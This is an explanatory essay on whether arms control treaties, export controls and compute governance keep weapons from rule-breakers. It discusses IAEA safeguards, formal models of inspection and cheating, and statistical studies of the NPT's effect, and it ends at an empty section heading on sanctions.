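# Do arms control regimes keep weapons from those who break the rules? Evidence from treaties, export controls and AI computing

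## Control regimes and the argument that only the law-abiding obey

A control regime is a set of rules that limits a weapon or technology, along with any inspections and penalties used to enforce them. Some regimes are treaties, like those on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Others are national laws that require firms to get a licence before selling certain goods abroad, or informal agreements among supplier governments about what none of them will sell. Nearly all have met the objection that they restrain only states and people who were never dangerous, since the dangerous ones break the rules.

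### The argument, from pistols to nanotechnology

Most people know the objection as a slogan from the American dispute over guns. Popik's *When guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns* traces the slogan in its title to a bumper sticker of December 1967, the earliest citation it lists. The Italian jurist Beccaria made the same argument in 1764. In *Of Crimes and Punishments*, he criticized laws against carrying arms for "disarming those only who are not disposed to commit the crime". He reasoned that a person ready to break the most sacred laws will hardly respect a minor one that is easy to break, so the law leaves victims worse off and attackers better off. Thomas Jefferson copied the passage into a notebook and is now often credited with it, as Monticello's *Laws that forbid the carrying of arms* explains.

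Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the same argument into the debate about emerging technology in 2000. *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, his essay for Wired, called for "relinquishment" of the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He feared that the products of these fields might copy themselves, and that knowledge alone might be enough for mass destruction, without mining or refining anything. His model was the US decision to give up biological weapons. As Joy told it, such weapons would take enormous effort to create but could then be duplicated easily, so an American programme would end up arming rogue states and terrorists. He expected verification (gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its obligations) to be difficult but possible, and hardest where forbidden work looks like legitimate work.

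The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He argued that abandoning broad fields would "only push these technologies underground", where work would continue without ethics or regulation and where terrorists, among others, would hold "a monopoly on deadly expertise". Yet he accepted narrower bans, including a proposed guideline against building anything that can replicate itself in a natural environment and a requirement that replicating machines fetch their instructions from a secure central server rather than carry them. Kurzweil did not explain why underground work would defeat a broad ban but not a narrow one. A plausible reason is that a narrow ban leaves most researchers working legally, so they have little to gain from hiding and are well placed to notice those who do.

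Taken apart, the argument has two premises and a conclusion that people often treat as a third:

1. A rule changes the conduct only of those who are willing to obey it.
2. Rule-breakers obtain the weapon anyway.
3. So the rule shifts power towards rule-breakers.

A rule-breaker here is a state, firm, group or person that seeks a controlled item in breach of a rule it accepted or is subject to. A state that never joined a treaty is an outsider, and it breaks no promise by building what the treaty forbids.

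Beccaria was writing about a law "the violation of which is so easy", a condition that the bumper sticker omits. That condition fits carrying a pistol in eighteenth-century Milan much better than it fits enriching uranium, so premise 2 has to be checked for each weapon. Joy's account of the biological decision raises a different difficulty, because if rule-breakers mostly copy or steal what more capable states have developed, restraint by the law-abiding reduces what rule-breakers can get.

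### Reaching an actor who will not obey

Premise 1 treats a rule as a request to the would-be offender, but a control regime can also change what others do. Suppliers can refuse to sell to the offender, inspectors can expose violations, and other states can impose penalties.

Refusing to supply an item is effective when few others can supply it and making it at home is hard. In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* (2016), the nuclear policy analyst James Acton counted nine states with plants both for enriching uranium and for reprocessing, which means separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. Five more only enriched and one only reprocessed. Vendors from seven countries made up the international market for power reactors. States can still get around a refusal. Iran, Pakistan and North Korea all enrich uranium with centrifuges whose design derives from technology illicitly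 acquired from Urenco, a European consortium. Acton estimated that a meaningful enrichment capability costs at least a few hundred million dollars, even with stolen designs and parts, which a determined government could afford but almost no terrorist group could.

Safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, are meant to expose violations. Their core method resembles an audit. The uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must equal the uranium-235 in the product plus what remains in the waste, and a gap suggests diversion, the movement of material from its declared use to a forbidden one. Because instruments have errors and inspectors can only sample, inspectors can reach statistical confidence but not certainty. They also cannot physically stop anyone from diverting material. Acton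 repeats a common comparison of safeguards to burglar alarms rather than door locks.

The risk of being caught deters states only if they expect a response. That response may be sanctions, a cut-off of trade, or bombing, as when Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Acton therefore argues that the deterrent value of safeguards depends on how likely a would-be violator thinks detection is and what consequences it expects.

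Inspection, unlike refusal and punishment, usually needs some cooperation from the rule-breaker, because the suspect controls access to its sites. States have lied to inspectors and shut them out. But Acton notes that, despite poor cooperation in Iran, North Korea and Syria, inspectors gathered enough evidence for the IAEA's governing board to find all three in breach of their safeguards agreements.

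### Access comes in degrees

"They got it anyway" sounds like a plain matter of fact, but it covers very different outcomes. Access is better described by five measures:

- **Success:** whether the actor ends up with something that works.
- **Delay:** how much later it gets there than it otherwise would have.
- **Quantity and quality:** how much it obtains and how good it is. The IAEA, for example, takes eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which it can no longer exclude a bomb.
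- **Price:** the money spent, and also the trade, allies or security lost along the way.
- **Risk of exposure:** how likely others are to find out while they can still act.

North Korea shows why a rule-breaker's success in getting a weapon does not by itself settle premise 2. The IAEA's board first found the country in breach in 1994. It left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first weapon in 2006. The control regime failed on the first measure but did rather well on the last, since other governments had twelve years' warning and North Korea gave up its place in a treaty that almost every other state has joined to get its bomb. We cannot tell from the dates how many of those twelve years the control regime caused and how many North Korean engineers would have needed anyway. Acton judges that the warning was real and that governments failed to use it effectively.

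Power shifts towards a rule-breaker only if the rule takes more from the obedient than from the rule-breaker. In the gun slogan, the law-abiding have handed in all their guns. The nuclear treaty, by contrast, lets five powers keep their arsenals, so a state that cheats to build its first bomb still faces thousands of other bombs. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes a tradition of arms control for advantage, which aims to keep weapons from dangerous states while preserving the lead of states content with the existing order. A cheat's non-nuclear neighbours are in a weaker position, since they gave up the option of building a bomb and must rely on an ally's arsenal. Premise 3 is more plausible still where rivals accept limits on the same kind of force and one of them cheats, as Germany and Japan did under the arms agreements between the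 world wars.

### The main regimes

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised to work towards disarmament. All other parties promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities, in return for continued access to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

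A party may also leave the treaty, though so far only North Korea has done so. Iran may follow. Its members of parliament were discussing withdrawal in mid-November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). On 23 November the chair of the parliament's national security committee said deputies were ready to pass an exit law under an emergency procedure, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026, in Russian). Disagreement over Iran had already helped prevent the treaty's review conference in May from agreeing on a document, the third conference in a row to end without one.

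The Nuclear Suppliers Group sets guidelines for sellers. Exporting countries formed it after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its 48 member governments agree by consensus on lists of sensitive goods and on conditions for selling them. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own law.

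Unlike the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban a class of weapon for everybody. The chemical convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors visit declared plants to check compliance. Acton considers this the only arrangement directly comparable to IAEA safeguards. The biological convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme while a party to it.

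Export controls are national rules that require a licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. Many of the goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A pressure gauge for a centrifuge plant may work just as well in an ordinary factory, and Acton cites an estimate that about 110 states can make at least some such components. Controls are therefore most likely to work at a chokepoint, an input that is essential, hard to replace and made by few suppliers.

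Advanced AI chips may be such a chokepoint. Compute governance builds on this idea and aims to steer AI development by tracking or restricting the chips and data centres that provide its processing power, or compute. It is the least developed of these regimes and still consists largely of US export controls on chips.

| Regime | Who inspects | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|
| NPT and IAEA | IAEA inspectors | The IAEA board can refer a breach to the UN Security Council; the Council or individual states can then act |
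| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nobody | Each member, under its own export law |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody | A party can complain to the Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Its own organisation | Members can suspend a violator's rights and take grave cases to the UN |
| Export controls | National officials, who also check some buyers abroad | National courts and agencies, through fines, prison and blacklists |
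| Compute governance | No international body yet | National export-control authorities |

The right-hand column often lists the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Those five are also the NPT's recognised nuclear powers. A state that one of them protects may face good inspectors but no collective punishment for breaking a treaty.

### The selection effect and the missing comparison

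NPT members rarely build nuclear weapons, which is what we would expect if the treaty worked, but also if it did nothing and only uninterested states signed it. This problem is called a selection effect, a distortion that arises when those who join or defy a regime already differed from the rest. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes to a group of "pessimists" the view that the treaty screens states without constraining them.

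Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of 100 states do not want a bomb and 20 do. All 80 sign a treaty, along with 5 of the 20. If the treaty has no effect and 40 per cent of the states that want a bomb get one, 2 of the 85 members succeed, about 2 per cent, compared with 6 of the 15 non-members, or 40 per cent. Membership seems to cut the risk seventeenfold. If the treaty instead halves the chances of the five members that want a bomb, 1 of the 85 succeeds, about 1 per cent, and the rate for non-members stays at 40 per cent. It would be hard to tell from these rates alone whether the treaty worked.

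The record can also make export controls look less effective than they are. Governments aim their tightest controls at the buyers they already suspect, so the record of those controls includes a disproportionate number of unusually determined opponents.

Both distortions arise because we cannot observe what would have happened without the regime. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them then and nine have them now. The treaty may explain the gap, or Kennedy may have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb. A government that considered a weapons programme and dropped it for fear of discovery may leave no visible sign. No state has produced a nuclear weapon while under the NPT and its safeguards. That record is impressive but partly a matter of definition, since North Korea left the treaty before it tested.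 The CSIS essay concludes that the treaty has probably made proliferation harder to do and easier to stop, but that data will probably never establish its true effect. Its sequel, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, examines whether statistics can identify that effect at all.

In a working paper, Kaplow (2015) argues that institutions that merely screen their members can still affect outcomes, because several of them together reveal what a state intends. A rule that only willing states accept can at least shorten the list of states to watch. One example is the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. By Acton's count for 2014, 65 non-nuclear NPT members did not have one in force, and only eleven of these had significant nuclear activities. Two of the eleven were Iran and Syria, both then in breach of their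 safeguards agreements.

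## What formal models say about when states cheat

Beccaria treats willingness to break rules as a fixed trait of the offender. Game theorists usually assume that any government will break a promise if it gains by doing so, and they ask what would make it better off keeping the promise. In their models, a rule works only through detection and punishment.

### A simple inspection game

Suppose a government has promised not to build a weapon and is considering building one in secret. Each year the programme runs, inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of discovering it. If the government finishes the weapon undiscovered, it gains a benefit of G. If inspectors find the programme first, the government gets no weapon and suffers a punishment of P.

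A programme that takes n years escapes notice with probability 0.8ⁿ. That is 33 per cent for a five-year programme and 80 per cent for a one-year programme. If q is the chance of escape, cheating is worth qG − (1 − q)P on average, leaving aside the programme's cost and any preference for early rewards. The government therefore has no reason to cheat if

P/G ≥ q/(1 − q)

For the five-year programme the right-hand side is 0.33/0.67, or about 0.5, so a punishment half as large as the prize is enough. For the one-year programme it is 0.8/0.2, so the punishment must be four times the prize. If the punishment is instead the same size as the prize, inspectors need a yearly detection rate of about 13 per cent to deter the five-year programme and 50 per cent to deter the one-year programme.

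Delaying a weapons programme therefore makes it easier to deter, even if it could still succeed. If suppliers' refusals stretch a one-year programme to five years, the punishment needed to deter it falls to about an eighth of what it was. Doubts about enforcement have the opposite effect. A government that sees only an even chance of any response will halve P in its calculations, so the threatened punishment has to be twice as large.

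### Bargaining over arms and inspections

This simple game assumes that inspectors have access. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why a state would let them in. Arms races waste money that both rivals could save by reaching a settlement, and a state can prove it is not arming by giving its rival enough access. Fear of cheating alone therefore cannot explain why rivals make so few deals.

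In their model, state B could build a new weapon and state A could monitor B. In each period A either acts against B, which ends the game, or proposes a division of whatever the two dispute. The action could be an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or a matching arms build-up, which are equivalent in the model because each is costly to A and protects its relative power. If A makes a proposal, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept, and whether to invest in the weapon. Each investment may succeed or fail. Success becomes public at once, since B wants the bargaining power that the weapon brings. After a failed investment A may or may not learn that B tried, but A never receives a false alarm.

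Coe and Vaynman assume that B would arm if there were no deal. A would then either tolerate this or take its costly action, and both outcomes are wasteful. Under a deal, B does not arm and A gives it better terms. In a closed deal, A relies on its own spies, intercepted messages and satellites. In an open deal, B also admits inspectors, permits overflights or reports on its activities.

A closed deal is possible only if

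δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | How much B values the next period relative to the present one (less than 1) |
| λ | Chance that one period's investment produces the weapon |
| τ | Chance that A detects an investment that has failed |
| k | Cost to B of one period's investment |
| W | Value of the future to B once it has the weapon |
| V | Value of the future to B if A catches and punishes it |
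| S | Surplus: what the deal is worth to both sides together, beyond what they would get if it collapsed |

The condition comes from comparing compliance with a single attempt to cheat. The most A can offer is the whole surplus, which makes compliance worth V + S to B. If B cheats, it pays k now. In the next period it has the weapon with probability λ. With probability (1 − λ)τ it has failed and A has caught it, which leaves it with V. Otherwise it has failed unnoticed and still enjoys the deal. B complies if

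δ(V + S) ≥ −k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)(V + (1 − τ)S)]

and rearranging the terms gives the first inequality. Its left side is the reward that B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating comes to light through success or detection. The right side is the temptation: the chance of gaining W instead of V, less the cost of trying.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose δ is 0.99, so the disputed issues are worth 100 in total over all future periods. A conflict now would leave A with 70 and B with 20 and destroy the other 10, but B could secure 50 once armed. If A would answer arming with conflict, then V is 20, S is 10 and W − V is 30. Let k be 0.2. When λ is 0.1, the temptation is 2.77, and A must detect at least 20 per cent of failed investments. When λ is 0.2, the temptation is 5.74, and A must detect at least 47 per cent. The example holds S and V fixed for simplicity.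 In the full model they can change with λ, because a state that arms quickly can expect more from a collapsed deal if A would tolerate its arming.

A larger surplus, S, lowers the detection rate needed. With λ at 0.1, doubling S to 20 reduces that rate from 20 per cent to about 4. The rate rises when both states can arm, as in Coe and Vaynman's online appendix, because one surplus then has to outweigh two temptations. If each side faces the temptation in the first example and S is again 10, each must detect about 51 per cent of the other's failed attempts.

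With the invented numbers, no deal is possible when λ is above about 0.34, even with perfect detection, because B would too often finish arming within a single period. Coe and Vaynman exclude this case by assuming that periods are short and that little arming can happen before A can react. That assumption is reasonable for battleships and enrichment plants, but not for a weapon that a state could finish before anyone could respond.

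The same logic explains why some limits need more monitoring than others. A state proficient in nuclear technology has a high λ and needs more monitoring than a beginner. A cap of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden bombs change the balance of power much more when the other side has none. Cyber weapons are harder to limit than warships because they are not large physical objects and they resemble civilian products. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later examined this difficulty for dual-use technology in general.

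### When inspection itself is the threat

If A cannot see enough from outside, B could open up until A can. Coe and Vaynman prove that some deal is then always possible, however great the temptation, if monitoring does not affect how a conflict would go. B accepts monitoring because the deal leaves it better off and the monitoring does it no harm.

Inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons usually also learn its layout, its defences and the condition of its other equipment. An open deal therefore has to meet a second condition: what A could gain by attacking with this knowledge, plus what B could gain by expelling the inspectors and arming, must not exceed the total value in dispute. In the example with λ at 0.1, B could secure about 23 of the 100 by expelling the inspectors and arming. If openness raises A's prospects in a conflict from 70 to more than about 77, no division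 of the 100 will satisfy both. With λ at 0.2, that limit falls to about 74. Faster arming therefore requires closer inspection, but it also lowers the amount of military exposure a deal can withstand.

Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. If it is severe, no level of access is both high enough to reassure A and low enough to be safe for B. Its severity depends partly on the weapon. A ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, might require inspectors to visit a small number of large plants. A ban on turning that material into bombs might require visits to many military bases, because the work is small, quick and easy to pass off as conventional explosives testing. The severity also depends on the state being inspected. Inspection reveals less in a country with a free press and civilian-owned plants than in one where the army runs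 the plants and the government hides its weaknesses.

So a state may refuse inspection even if it has nothing forbidden to hide, as Coe and Vaynman argue Iraq did before the 2003 war. Their other historical evidence comes from the years between the world wars and from the Cold War.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in treaties signed at Washington and London but could not agree on limits for armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or checking the size of their guns. But aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription let countries expand their armies quickly. Inspection could have helped, and both the British and the French believed it had worked when Allied supervisors checked Germany's disarmament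 under the Treaty of Versailles. But Britain would not accept inspectors at home. Its leaders feared that inspectors would expose what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard" and show France how little Britain's promise of protection against Germany was worth.

A rival explanation is that states chose to limit weapons suited to attack. Coe and Vaynman found little support for it in conference transcripts and internal British and American discussions. Governments debated which weapons were offensive, but each described the weapons it relied on as defensive.

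The naval treaties were harder to monitor than this account implies. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, list repeated violations. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. They also cite the historian Robert Kaufman's finding that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that spies could miss small excesses in tonnage, which the Admiralty considered marginal. Monitoring from outside seems to have worked for counting large ships but much less well for estimating their weight.

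During the Cold War, new ways of monitoring made some deals possible. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but reached a deal in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which could count missile silos without the other side's permission. Satellites could not reliably track intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers, so the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 needed inspectors. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either. In the second round, the United States asked for access to only one production plant, where a sensor could recognise banned missiles as they left without revealing the design of permitted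 ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals' secrecy did more to protect bureaucratic waste than military power.

These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was from the same negotiations whose outcome they want to explain. This is a problem in the Soviet case because much of the change was in the leaders' opinion of what inspectors could learn, which an outsider could hardly have measured in advance. Coe and Vaynman also note that the arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures how important the cases are, but the trade-off may explain only part of that spending.

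### High compliance and shallow treaties

A model in which governments calculate every move may exaggerate the need for threats. In *On Compliance*, the lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that it is more useful to assume that states tend to keep their agreements. Officials have little time to keep weighing the pros and cons of every treaty, bureaucracies follow established rules, and governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests in the first place. Chayes and Chayes attribute most breaches to vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use, and prefer consultation, technical help and openness. Scholars call this the managerial school.

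Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally high but dispute the reason. They argue that states may choose treaties that require little of them. They compare this to school orchestras that make no more mistakes after a 75 per cent cut in rehearsals. A school board member might conclude that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestras may have switched to easier music. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

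They illustrate the link between depth and enforcement with two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Each would like the other to cut its tariffs while keeping its own high. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent will hold if each country threatens to abandon it for two periods after a violation. Deeper cuts require longer punishments, and even a threat to abandon the treaty permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the numbers they chose, including a discount factor of 0.95, but deeper cuts require longer punishments whenever the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating.

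Cold War treaties give their argument some support. SALT I froze the number of land-based missile launchers, but the United States was building none at the time and the Soviet Union could finish those it had under construction. SALT II allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Good compliance with such terms is weak evidence that states would accept a real sacrifice.

The later treaties are harder to reconcile with this thesis. The INF Treaty abolished a whole class of missiles and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut warheads by 40 per cent, yet neither had provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that these treaties may be less deep than they look, because their depth is measured against the plans of a Soviet system that was disappearing. That is plausible, but it makes their thesis difficult to refute, because any deep treaty that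 succeeds without punishment can be reclassified as shallow by revising the estimate of what its members would otherwise have done.

Chayes and Chayes, of the managerial school, reply that governments partly discover their interests while negotiating, so there may be no fixed baseline from which to measure depth. They also treat a general tendency to comply as a working assumption that no data could confirm or refute, and say that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance. Defenders of the school could add that arms control is an unusually hard case for their view and that environmental agreements work differently. But *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in a set of environmental agreements. States seem to add enforcement when they ask more of one another, though this does not establish that enforcement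 caused them to comply.

The treaties on oil pollution by tankers suggest that the two schools' explanations partly overlap. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and ships exceeded the limits many times over. Later rules required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check in port, and compliance became almost perfect. Managerialists credit transparency, while Downs and colleagues point out that the same rules let ports detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

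Applied to weapons, the shallow-treaty argument supports much of the popular objection, since many agreements may bind states that would have complied anyway. Downs and colleagues conclude that governments that want deeper agreements should improve enforcement. Punishing a violation need not end the treaty, although it does in the simplest models. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that neither SALT II nor the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences collapsed over Soviet violations. The UN Security Council also imposed sanctions on Iran without any party leaving the NPT. Lesser penalties such as sanctions are easier to carry out than ending a treaty, and other parties can lift them if the violator returns to compliance.

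### Great powers as enforcers

Someone still has to take on the burden of punishing cheaters. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the United States and the Soviet Union did this together. Each had seen the spread of nuclear weapons disrupt relations with its allies. By colluding, they could share the burden of enforcement, and neither had to fear that the other would exploit its restraint. The resulting regime resembled a cartel that forced some states to comply, combined with a bargain that most accepted willingly.

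On their account, neither voluntary compliance nor enforcement would have been enough alone. The superpowers could not have coerced every state that might want a bomb, so they needed most states to comply voluntarily. But states that give up the bomb also want assurance that their neighbours will not get one, which they get from expecting the rules to be enforced. Obedience by law-abiding states therefore helps against rule-breakers by leaving fewer of them to police, whereas Beccaria expected the obedience of the law-abiding to help rule-breakers.

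Coe and Vaynman document the collusion in the negotiation and enforcement of the NPT, and find support for their predictions in data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They infer that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies. That inference depends on their theory, because data on the superpowers' reactions are only indirect evidence of how many bombs those reactions prevented. In *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider Cold War. In his view, strategic parity pushed the superpowers towards accepting the status quo, and both put other strategic aims ahead of non-proliferation when these conflicted. If he is right, enforcement was a by-product of a particular balance of power and may weaken when that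 balance changes.

### Uncertainty and the choice to make a deal

Coe and Vaynman's model of inspections assumes that each side fully knows the other's incentives. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) drops that assumption. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and asks why some provide for intrusive inspection while others rely on states to report on themselves. She attributes the difference to uncertainty caused by domestic politics. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest makes outsiders less sure whether a state still has the incentives they thought it had.

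This can produce agreements in two ways. States that trusted each other and relied on informal restraint now hedge by putting that restraint in writing and exchanging modest amounts of information. States that were sure their rival would cheat may now risk a deal, but only with strong monitoring.

Invented numbers again illustrate the second path. Suppose a deal brings a gain of 2 if the rival is honest and a loss of 3 if it cheats. Monitoring cuts the loss from cheating to 0.5 but subtracts 0.3 from the payoff in either case. If a government thinks its rival is 90 per cent likely to cheat, it expects to lose from a deal even with monitoring (−0.55). If it thinks the odds are even, it expects to lose from an unmonitored deal (−0.5) but gain from a monitored one (+0.45). If it thinks cheating is only 10 per cent likely, it expects to gain slightly more without monitoring (+1.5) than with it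 (+1.45). Intrusive inspection therefore makes sense in the middle case, when the government has become unsure about a rival it used to distrust.

The INF Treaty is Vaynman's main example. In September 1987, President Reagan's advisers met with him and argued over verification and whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been assessing Reagan's weakness after the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republicans' election losses. The two governments signed the treaty that December. Most scholars treat uncertainty as a cause of conflict, but Vaynman concludes that in this case it probably helped the two sides reach agreement.

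A selection effect can make export controls look weaker than they are. If she is right, it can also distort the record of inspections, because states demand strict inspections mainly of rivals they distrust.

### Conditions without frequencies

In Coe and Vaynman's model, nobody cheats on a deal, because both sides know all the model's parameters and make only deals that will be kept. Real governments do break agreements, so the causes must lie outside the model. A leader may misjudge the chance of detection, a new government may want the weapon more than its predecessor, or a defeated state may have signed under duress. The model shows what makes cheating tempting, but it cannot predict how many states will cheat.

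No one has precisely measured λ or τ for a real weapons programme. Historians can say that an Admiralty official thought secret battleships unlikely, which implies a high τ, but whether the inequality holds may depend on whether the chance of detection is 20 or 47 per cent. More generally, Downs argues that how often enforcement is necessary depends on how often states face a real temptation to cheat, and that this "cannot be derived from game theory". It has to be found by counting what states actually did.

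## What statistics show about treaties, sanctions and nuclear supply

Nuclear weapons are the easiest weapons to study statistically, because few states have tried to build them and researchers have tried to list every attempt. Most of the studies use country-years, a table with one row for each country in each year. The row for Brazil in 1980, for example, might record whether Brazil was pursuing a bomb, whether it belonged to the NPT, how industrialised it was and how many military disputes it had. Researchers then use a statistical model to estimate whether weapons programmes are rarer among treaty members, after allowing for the other factors.

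Statistical studies disagree about whether the NPT reduces proliferation. Danny Bressler, who wrote the two CSIS essays on the NPT, reproduces a tally that the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made of 13 such studies. Six found that treaty membership went with less proliferation, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Poor data explain some of the disagreement. Governments hide their weapons programmes, so researchers differ about when each one started and ended, and there are so few programmes that reclassifying one or two can change a study's conclusion.

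### Matching members with similar non-members

Fuhrmann and Lupu's own study, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), tries to remove the selection effect. In the earlier example of 100 states, a fair test would compare the 5 members that want a bomb with the 15 non-members that want one. If the treaty does nothing, 40 per cent of each group gets a bomb. If it halves the members' chances, their rate falls to 20 per cent while the non-members' rate stays at 40 per cent.

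Real data do not show which states want a bomb, so Fuhrmann and Lupu use a substitute, each state's estimated probability of ratifying the NPT. The estimate uses the state's general willingness to join treaties, which they infer from the treaties it has joined, much as political scientists infer legislators' views from their votes. They then pair country-years that are similar on this probability and other variables but differ in NPT membership. A regression on the matched sample estimates the effect of membership.

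Fuhrmann and Lupu put the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 6.65 per cent for a non-member and 1.14 per cent for a member. If those rates held for ten years and each year were independent, the probability of pursuing a bomb at some point would be about 50 per cent for the non-member (1 − 0.9335¹⁰) and about 11 per cent for the member (1 − 0.9886¹⁰). They also found that members were less likely to succeed in acquiring a weapon.

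The ten-year figures are probably much too high as forecasts. The political scientist Nicholas Miller uses similar data in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). His rates imply that states started weapons programmes about 15 times in some 6,200 country-years between 1954 and 2000, or 0.24 per cent a year. Fuhrmann and Lupu's rate for non-members, 6.65 per cent, is more than 25 times higher. This may be partly because matching leaves an unusual group of non-members. They may also count every year in which a state was pursuing a bomb, while Miller counts only the year in which it started. A single ten-year programme would then count ten times, and those ten years would not be independent of one another. The sixfold gap between members and non-members is more informative than either group's rate.

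### A hidden wish for the bomb

Bressler calls this study the most credible statistical answer so far, but he doubts that statistics can settle the question. The ideal experiment would rerun history without the NPT, and the next best would assign membership to states at random, but neither is possible. He calls the question "fundamentally unidentified", a term from the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke.

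Some members never wanted nuclear weapons. Others may have wanted them but joined under pressure from allies, then found that inspections and the threat of penalties made a programme too risky. In a few, a new government may have regretted its predecessor's signature but feared the alarm that withdrawal would cause. All of these states have reason to say that they never wanted a bomb. A state that wanted one but held back can therefore look identical in the data to one that never did.

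Fuhrmann and Lupu respond with sensitivity tests, which estimate how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to overturn their result. Bressler reports that it would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their findings. For a rough sense of scale, suppose the treaty has no effect and only states with a hidden wish for the bomb ever pursue it. That wish would have to be 5.8 times as common among the matched non-members as among the members to produce their respective rates of 6.65 and 1.14 per cent. If states without the wish sometimes pursue a bomb too, the ratio has to be higher still.

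A small flaw in the matching is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. But pessimists about the NPT think the flaw is large. They argue that states stay out of the treaty mainly because they want the bomb, and India, Israel and Pakistan fit that description well. The tests also concern the direction of the effect more than its size, so the treaty might cut the risk by half rather than by five-sixths. The study makes it harder to believe that the NPT had no effect, but it gives only a rough idea of the effect's size.

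Evidence from other nuclear treaties confirms that selection is a problem. Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, studied 109 states that were eligible to join regional treaties banning nuclear weapons. States with recent military conflicts or nuclear-related resources, which have more reason or more ability to build a bomb, were less likely to ratify. However, states that expected conflict with a nuclear power were more likely to ratify, so joining does not always mean that a state feels safe. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* lists international pressure among the main explanations scholars give for joining. The pessimists have difficulty explaining why a state joins under pressure, because it may have wanted the weapon it gave up.

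Many studies use NPT membership as a variable, but it distinguishes poorly between states because nearly all of them are now members. Kaplow proposes a "nonproliferation score" to estimate a state's underlying preferences, drawing on the idea that several agreements together reveal more than one. Such a score could improve the matching, but it has a similar weakness to Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate, because a government that joins every agreement to avoid suspicion will look more peaceful than it is. Kaplow calls the regime's record a "surprising success" in the subtitle of his later book, *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022).

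### Sanctions and the states that never started

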